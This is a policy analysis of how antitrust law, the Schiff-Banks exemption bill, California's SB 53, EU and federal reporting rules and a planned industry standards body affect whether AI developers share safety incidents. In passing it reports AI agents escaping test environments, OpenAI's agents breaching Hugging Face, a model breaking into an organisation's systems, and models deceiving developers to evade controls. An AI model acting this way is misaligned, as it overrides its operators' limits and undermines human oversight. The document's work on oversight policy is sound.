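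In April 2026, the press reported that members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing signs of distillation. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later seemed to give Congress a different account. Just Security quotes him as testifying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

Both accounts can be true, because Meserole distinguished between identifying distillation and countering it. Members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, so they had presumably discussed that to some extent. They could have described suspicious accounts to each other without discussing how any of them would respond.

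A company that describes a suspicious pattern to its competitors is sharing a fact, but a joint response might require several companies to refuse the same customers or restrict access to their newest models together. If only two of three companies with equally capable models restrict access, a distiller can use the third. An effective response might therefore need the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most severely.

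In written testimony, Meserole asks for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust law, and says guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". Meserole also asks for the same clarity on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. An antitrust exemption alone would therefore not settle every legal question.

Distillation attacks are a good test of whether antitrust law deters sharing, because companies have few other reasons to stay silent about them. The attackers are outsiders, every American developer loses if they succeed, and a company can report an attack without admitting much fault. If companies still hold back, antitrust law is a plausible reason. But a company also has other reasons to conceal its own model's escape, so silence about distillation is weak evidence of why companies hide their own failures.

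### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 public attention moved from sharing safety incidents to delaying AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced AI so that researchers could understand the dangers. OpenAI head Sam Altman, SpaceXAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Amodei expected antitrust problems and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

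OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the work could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, Claims Journal reported.

This is good evidence that one leading developer considers some safety cooperation legal already. Just Security also accepts that existing law presumably allows some sharing about AI security risks. But Lehane did not specify how far the companies could go. Coordination on safety could include both sharing information about jailbreaks and agreeing to delay a model, and OpenAI's confidence is much easier to justify for sharing information about jailbreaks.

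The Trump administration objected to an exemption for a different reason. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging," meaning that the companies were seeking an advantage that would keep competitors out.

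The objection is reasonable if the leading companies could use an exemption to set rules for everyone else. It is weaker against a voluntary pause by only the leading companies, which would give smaller rivals time to catch up. It has little force against sharing warnings about jailbreaks, as long as smaller companies can join. The administration itself seems to accept some cooperation, since it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

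Critics outside the government also distrust the companies' request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But they also propose a structure for safety talks between the companies until Washington provides better leadership.

### Subscribers go to court

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is the exchange of public statements on 12 September. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made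 Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a legal commentary site.

The companies can reply that executives who express the same opinion in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs will need to show an agreement, and public support for slower development is weak evidence of one. In September the case was at its earliest stage, and the court had not decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. The court seems to have issued no ruling by early December.

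The lawsuit concerns delay and does not challenge the exchange of safety facts. Nor do the plaintiffs object to companies asking Congress for an exemption. But the lawsuit could still discourage sharing. Plaintiffs who suspect a secret agreement will want to see the companies' messages to each other, and a court could order the companies to hand them over. A researcher's frank account of an escape might then become evidence, even if it had nothing to do with a slowdown. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can also collect three times their losses, so a company may avoid a conversation even if it has only a small chance of leading to a lawsuit.

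### What the Schiff and Banks bill would protect

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. The bill would exempt some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law and covers six kinds of risk.

| Risk covered by the bill | Example of what a developer could share |
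|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that threatens national security | Signs that an account is copying a model |
| Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | A jailbreak that obtains such help |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A test in which a model learned to disable a power grid |
| A substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down AI | An escape from a test environment |
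| AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers | Evidence that a model can advance AI research without human help |
| Weaknesses that let intruders create one of these dangers or serve one of the four countries | A flaw that would let someone copy a model |

The bill defines a risk as the "potential" for AI to do one of these things, so a developer could share a near miss as well as an accident. This goes further than the Forum's agreement, which does not clearly cover a company's own accidents. But the exemption would probably not cover a jailbreak that only makes a model abusive, or one that leaks an ordinary customer's data. Companies could still share those, as they can now, but without the exemption.

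To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to share information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows an insubstantial part of the exchange to serve other purposes. A company that receives information would have to use it for security and set up reasonable internal controls against other uses. The company might lose the exemption if a rival's warning reached its sales team.

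The exemption would not stop anyone from suing. A company relying on it would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. It would therefore have a reason to keep careful records of what it shared and why, although the risk of other lawsuits is a reason not to. Cautious lawyers might still want to approve each message.

Developers could share information without telling the government, but before delaying a model together, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval, and the department would have to keep the notice confidential. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that broke antitrust law, and the exemption would not protect companies whose actions were likely to increase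 AI security risks overall.

Parts of the bill do not fit well with the theory of relational contracts. Developers could strengthen a promise to share by linking it to other business, but the exclusive-purpose rule would make this legally risky, because a promise tied to a deal on computing power would no longer be only about security.

The bill's protection for sharing also does not extend to boycotts. A developer can decide by itself to stop sharing with another that withholds a finding. But if five members agreed to shut out a sixth, the sixth might call this a boycott, so group punishment would carry more legal risk than individual punishment. Developers that agreed to refuse to serve a suspected distiller could face the same complaint, though they might avoid it by notifying the department under the provision on delays, which also covers limits on the use of AI.

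### The precedent of 2015

Congress has dealt with a similar worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share this information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April the agencies announced that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement described how they would enforce the law, but it could not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

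The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act followed in December 2015. It exempted private companies from antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. S. 5105 copies this approach and adds the provision on agreed delays. But it deals only with antitrust, whereas the 2015 Act also protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Under S. 5105, someone harmed by an AI model could still use a developer's message to a rival as evidence of negligence.

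Just Security writes that the 2015 Act may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed, but it made the law far clearer. It gives no figures for how much more companies shared afterwards, which would better show whether antitrust law had been holding them back. An antitrust exemption also does not stop companies from free-riding.

The 2015 protections were also temporary. Congress left their renewal out of the previous defence bill, and they were due to expire on 30 January 2026, as MeriTalk reported. In July the sponsors of S. 5105 still described sharing cyber threat information as allowed under existing law. S. 5105 has no expiry date, which would suit companies whose promises depend on expecting to deal with each other many more times.

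### An uncertain route through Congress

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version of S. 5105 in the House as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required companies planning a delay to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general. Either could have withdrawn the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise being unreasonably anticompetitive. S. 5105 leaves out the FTC and the power to withdraw the exemption, so companies would have less reason to fear that an official could end their protection.

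The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). AIP's tracker entry *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for a matching House bill. Neither bill seems to have advanced further on its own.

Reports from mid-September differ on whether the exemption was in the defence bill. Claims Journal quoted an unnamed person who said it had been "folded into" the bill but thought any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, although the headline says only that they "sought" it. The exemption may have been in an early draft and then been dropped during negotiations.

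*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had. Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December. If the final version omits the exemption and S. 5105 does not pass separately, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027.

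A separate, more modest bipartisan bill in Congress would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Official guidance could help companies recognise attacks but, unlike an exemption, would not protect them from private antitrust suits.

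### An obstacle or an excuse

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) includes endorsements of S. 5105 from Google and many advocacy groups. One endorser, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, said that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". It is unclear whether they would then start to share or find another reason not to.

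The repeated game gives a rough idea of what an exemption could change. Suppose antitrust risk accounts for 1 of the 4 units a developer loses by sharing an ordinary finding, and 1 of the 20 units it loses by admitting a serious incident.

| Situation | Lowest δ with antitrust risk | Lowest δ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary findings, every silence discovered | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary findings, one silence in five discovered | 0.77 | 0.68 |
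| A serious incident, every silence discovered | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The exemption encourages companies to share ordinary findings but has less effect on a serious incident, because most of the harm from admitting one is unrelated to antitrust law. With the exemption and a δ of 0.7, a company would share ordinary findings even if its rival detected only one in five cases of withholding, but it would still hide the serious incident. The exemption would matter more if antitrust risk accounted for a larger part of the expected harm from sharing, as it may for a joint response to distillation.

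Events in 2026 also suggest that antitrust law is not the main reason companies keep quiet about their own incidents. OpenAI could have published what its staff saw in late May without any rival's agreement, so antitrust law cannot explain why it waited until August. The law better explains why companies stay silent about findings too dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, because companies can safely share those only in private.

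Removing antitrust law as an excuse for silence could still be useful in itself. Suppose developer B thinks developer A is equally likely to be candid or secretive. Under present law, a candid A might tell B nothing in 60 per cent of quarters, either because its lawyers object or because it has nothing to report, while a secretive A might be silent in 90 per cent. After one silent quarter, B's confidence that A is candid falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. If an exemption reduced a candid company's silent quarters to 20 per cent and left a secretive company's at 90, one silent quarter would lower B's confidence to 18 per cent. B could more easily tell when A was breaking its promise to share, and A would have more reason to keep it.

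Legal risks other than antitrust also make lawyers cautious. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted more investigations by Congress. It advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A promise to share incidents is a voluntary commitment, and a company that breaks it might have to explain itself to officials as well as to its rivals. That gives companies more reason to keep such a promise, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against making it, or to keep it vague.

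If Congress passes the exemption, how developers respond to distillation will be the earliest sign of how much antitrust law was holding them back. If they soon begin to block the same fraudulent accounts, after years of saying that they could not discuss distillation, that will show the law was a real obstacle. If they also begin to warn each other about their own escapes and near misses, the law was deterring more sharing than we would expect, given developers' other reasons to keep quiet.

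## Mandatory reporting and independent bodies

An antitrust exemption would allow but not require AI developers to warn each other. Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents, and both companies and governments have proposed new bodies to collect or check such reports. How these rules and bodies affect trust between rivals depends largely on who can read the reports. They could make trust less necessary. They could also strengthen it by exposing companies that don't disclose incidents, or weaken it by making companies less dependent on rivals' private warnings.

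### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under this law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

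The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

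- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

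A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes, so embarrassment probably deters companies more than the fine does.

A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Other developers are not on that list, and they cannot obtain the report through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies lawmakers see may leave out what a company calls a trade secret.

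Rivals will be able to learn something from an annual summary, which California lists as first due on 1 January 2027. But the summary must combine incidents and remove names, and it must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A developer might learn that a model had escaped in the past year, but not whose it was or how it escaped.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from these incidents with the rest of the industry. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that other developers as well as governments need this information, because a company that hears of a new danger can revise its safety policies. So far, the laws in California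 and Europe have helped governments much more than rival developers.

### Would the law have helped in July?

State officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet California's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's AI safety law, SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation.

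A lower threshold would have made little difference to the July announcement. OpenAI worked out its role on 20 July and told the public the next day, two weeks before a California report would have been due.

Suppose SB 53 had covered near misses during testing, and OpenAI's staff had recognised one in late May when they saw agents reaching the internet. OpenAI would have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services by mid-June. Anthropic, whose own model broke into an organisation's systems that month, would have heard nothing unless officials passed on a warning. A broader reporting duty would therefore help other developers only if it also gave the state a way to alert them.

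GovAI's brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations, most of which address problems that the year's incidents had already exposed.

| GovAI's recommendation | Its bearing on the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the known incidents happened there |
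| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Anthropic changed its own explanation within two months |
| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | A frank report can now help someone sue the company that wrote it |
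| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them, and ensure that the industry learns the lessons | Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement |

The first five recommendations would make it harder for a developer to stay silent about an incident or make an incomplete account easier to correct. A safe harbour would make admitting an incident less risky, as limits on punishment do for pilots. But if it covered only reports to the state, a frank message to a rival could still be used as evidence in court. Only the final recommendation would guarantee rivals a warning even if the developer didn't want to give one.

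OpenAI has also asked for a broader law, and in August became the first major developer to request changes to SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But its definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose confidential information. That includes the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the visa applications, the false police tip or the messages on the German wiki.

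A company that has already disclosed an incident has good reason to want a reporting duty for all developers, because its rivals would have to disclose their incidents too. It also has less to lose by proposing a definition of a reportable incident that covers the one it disclosed, since that incident is already public.

### The federal government's approach

In October 2026 Anthropic's report on the visa applications led the White House's Super Intelligence Force to demand that developers disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force chose Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, Hoefer reports.

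The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such systems. By its definition, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and in doing so weakens either the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

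This definition covers much of what the Frontier Model Forum's agreement leaves unclear. An escape that an engineer stops within minutes would count as an incident or a near miss. But the federal definition excludes most jailbreaks, which the Forum's agreement explicitly names, because it treats an agent's response to an attacker's prompt as instructed.

Two honest companies could still disagree about which incidents are "significant", much as Credit Suisse and its American bankers disagreed over pay. The practices call for each company to set its own criteria for severity, and the agencies list a common scoring system as future work.

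The three reporting practices concern affected parties, the government and the public. Hoefer adds that the agencies have created channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to them. A federal agency that received similar reports from two developers could warn a third, but it would need to decide how much to reveal. In May more than 400 people attended a federal workshop on managing AI incidents. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed areas for future work, including information sharing and the division of responsibilities.

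The federal practices could indirectly become binding in California. SB 53 lets the state accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but fell short would then break California law. The state would first have to judge that the voluntary practices were strict enough, which is far from certain.

### How a duty changes the value of trust

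A reporting law can both strengthen and weaken voluntary sharing. If rivals can read the reports, they are more likely to notice when a partner has kept something from them. But the reports may also replace part of what the partner would have told them. Each company would then lose less information if the relationship ended, so it would have less reason to protect the relationship.

Suppose again that a developer gains *b* = 10 by hearing a finding and loses *c* = 4 by sharing one. A rival discovers a withheld finding with probability *m*, and *f* is the fallback. Combining the two earlier conditions, a company keeps sharing if

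δ ≥ *c*/(*c* + *m*(*b* − *c* − *f*)).

| What rivals can read | Chance of noticing a silence, *m* | Fallback, *f* | Lowest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because reports are confidential | 0.2 | 0 | 0.77 |
| A notice naming the developer and the kind of incident | 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| A report with some technical detail | 0.5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| A report with most of the technical detail | 0.5 | 5 | 0.89 |

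The short notice supports trust the most. If B learns from it that A had an escape and kept quiet, B still needs A to explain what happened. A detailed report reveals A's silence equally well but leaves less for A to explain. California's reports are closest to the first row, so the law at present probably does little to support or undermine sharing between rivals.

Detailed reports may still be the better choice. Developers with a δ of 0.6 would share fully if the law required only short notices, and each would learn findings worth 10 a round. If the law required the most detailed reports, they would stop sharing privately and each would learn findings worth only 5 a round. But at a δ of 0.5, none of the four arrangements sustains sharing, so short notices give rivals almost nothing useful, while the most detailed reports still provide findings worth 5. The case for requiring technical detail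 by law is stronger when developers value their future dealings less.

These figures hold only if companies obey the law. A developer willing to hide an escape from its rivals may hide it from the state too. The figures also apply only to events the law covers, which do not include an ordinary jailbreak found by a red team.

Reporting a serious incident to the state, even confidentially, can make it easier to share with a competitor. In an earlier example, A kept an escape quiet because A would lose 20 by admitting it, and its relationship with B was worth only 14. If the law has made A tell the state, A already bears part of that risk. A might then lose only another 12 by telling B, which is less than the relationship is worth, so A would tell B.

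The Frontier Model Forum worries about the opposite effect, that private sharing could trigger a duty to report. If this risk raised the cost of sharing a finding from 4 to 5, the lowest workable δ with confidential reports would rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

How much this matters depends on how lawmakers write the duty. Under SB 53 a developer must report a critical incident whether or not it has told anyone else, so warning a rival creates no new obligation. In borderline cases, however, a message to a rival could still be used as evidence of when the company discovered an incident and how serious its staff thought it was. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by barring officials from using such messages to prove that a report was late. Exempting companies from reporting incidents they had shared privately would go much further than is needed to address the Forum's concern.

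### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

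*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Li Jia, in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. In September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

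The authority would set standards for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, and certify independent auditors. According to Li, it would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The founders had not decided whether it should run tests itself, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Common reporting standards would make current promises less vague by giving developers the same written rule to consult when they disagree about whether an escape is "relevant". Certified auditors could also make it harder for a company to stay silent about an incident, provided they could examine its internal records as well as the model it sells. Neither standards nor auditors would do much to reduce what a company loses by admitting a failure.

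The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. Federal law requires most American brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of a government agency. Nobody has set out what the AI authority could do to a member that hid an incident. Without penalties or inspections, it could resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members enjoyed a better reputation without cutting pollution any faster than other firms.

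The choice of staff could make some difference. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano could both probably tell when an account was incomplete, but rivals might not trust someone with ties to OpenAI to judge the company's incidents impartially.

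Membership is also unsettled. Li reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that the standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the largest companies writing them.

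That objection applies most strongly to expensive testing requirements, which could keep small companies out of the market. A standard form for describing an escape would take little effort to fill in, and small developers could benefit from reading the results. They would have more reason to complain if the authority set the form but passed the reports only to its founders.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public concern. The authority's founders could reduce that suspicion by publishing its powers before its list of members.

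### A sharing centre and two international schemes

*AI Security Priorities* calls for a dedicated, trusted system through which AI developers, other industries and the government can exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. It also calls for the government to share classified threat intelligence with the developers.

A centre of this kind could help when some developers benefit less from sharing than others. A leading developer may gain only 5 by hearing a rival's finding and lose 4 by sharing its own, so sharing is worthwhile for it only if δ is at least 0.8. If the centre also gave it government intelligence worth 3 a round, the leader would gain 8, and a δ of 0.5 would be enough. This works only if the centre withholds the intelligence from companies that stop contributing. Otherwise the leader would have no more reason to share than before, and the centre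 would have the same free-riding problem as the banks' centre for cyberattacks. But withholding warnings about foreign spies from a careless developer could endanger everyone, so the government might be unwilling to make that threat.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot at a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI also see serious failures and near misses, many of which no law requires anyone to report.

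The common categories would make duties clearer. Reports from users could also reveal some failures that a developer had kept quiet or never noticed, but they would rarely reveal an escape inside the developer's own test environment.

Agreeing on incident categories should be much easier than exchanging incident reports. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examined what the British and American government AI institutes should pass to their foreign counterparts. The paper places definitions of incidents among the safest things to share and detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies among the riskiest, because a leak could help someone steal a model.

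Thurnherr also warns that companies may withhold information from their own government if that government shares too much abroad and the law does not require them to report it. Singapore's pilot could therefore discourage a company from admitting an incident if it was willing to tell one government but not twenty. A pilot that exchanged short descriptions of what failed, without the company's name or security details, would carry less of this risk.

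Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which the Forum's agreement does not clearly require. The promise could help because a company that expects others to send alerts has more reason to send its own. But the Call sets no deadlines, so a signatory that warned the others three months late could say it had kept its promise. The promise also does not make hidden incidents easier to discover.

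### What a private warning can do, and what a law can

The best argument for voluntary sharing is that an engineer can warn a counterpart at another developer the same afternoon. The engineer can send the exact wording of a jailbreak, answer questions about it, and say if the cause is uncertain, and the counterpart can start on a fix at once. By contrast, a developer has up to 15 days to send California a short description of an incident, and the official who reads it may not work on a model that needs fixing.

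Official deadlines can also lead to unreliable reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this may happen when a report is due before the company has found the root cause. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins, which it wrote quickly and later partly withdrew, suggests the concern is reasonable, although no law had set that deadline. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers amend their reports as they learn more.

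Mandatory reporting is most useful where, under the repeated-game model, voluntary sharing is expected to fail. A law still applies to a leading developer that has nothing to learn from its rivals, to a company that expects the rivalry to end soon, and to an incident so damaging to admit that no relationship with rivals would justify disclosing it. It also covers developers outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI. Because every company has the same duty, an honest one is less likely to be alone in admitting its failures.

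A law can also protect people outside the relationship. Two developers that trusted each other completely might tell each other about every escape and tell nobody else, and their trust would make the secret easier to keep. Each could then fix its own models while customers, victims and governments remained unaware of the danger.

An authority often cannot detect what a company leaves out of its reports any better than a rival can. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting employees and members of the public report incidents too. Rules on preserving data would help investigators check a company's account later, and independent auditors might find incidents that the company's own staff missed.

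Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems run by regulators and those run by agencies that have no power to punish. AI developers could use both, sending a short notice of a serious incident to an authority that can penalise them for hiding one, and a fuller technical account to a neutral body that passes the lessons to other developers. The notice requirement would expose companies that stay silent, and legal protection for the fuller account would make candour less risky. NASA and the FAA divide the work in a similar way in aviation.

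Under that arrangement, developers would still depend on each other for warnings about most red-team findings, because private sharing would remain the fastest source and often the only one. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is seldom reportable, and a law requiring companies to report every such jailbreak would overwhelm officials with minor cases.
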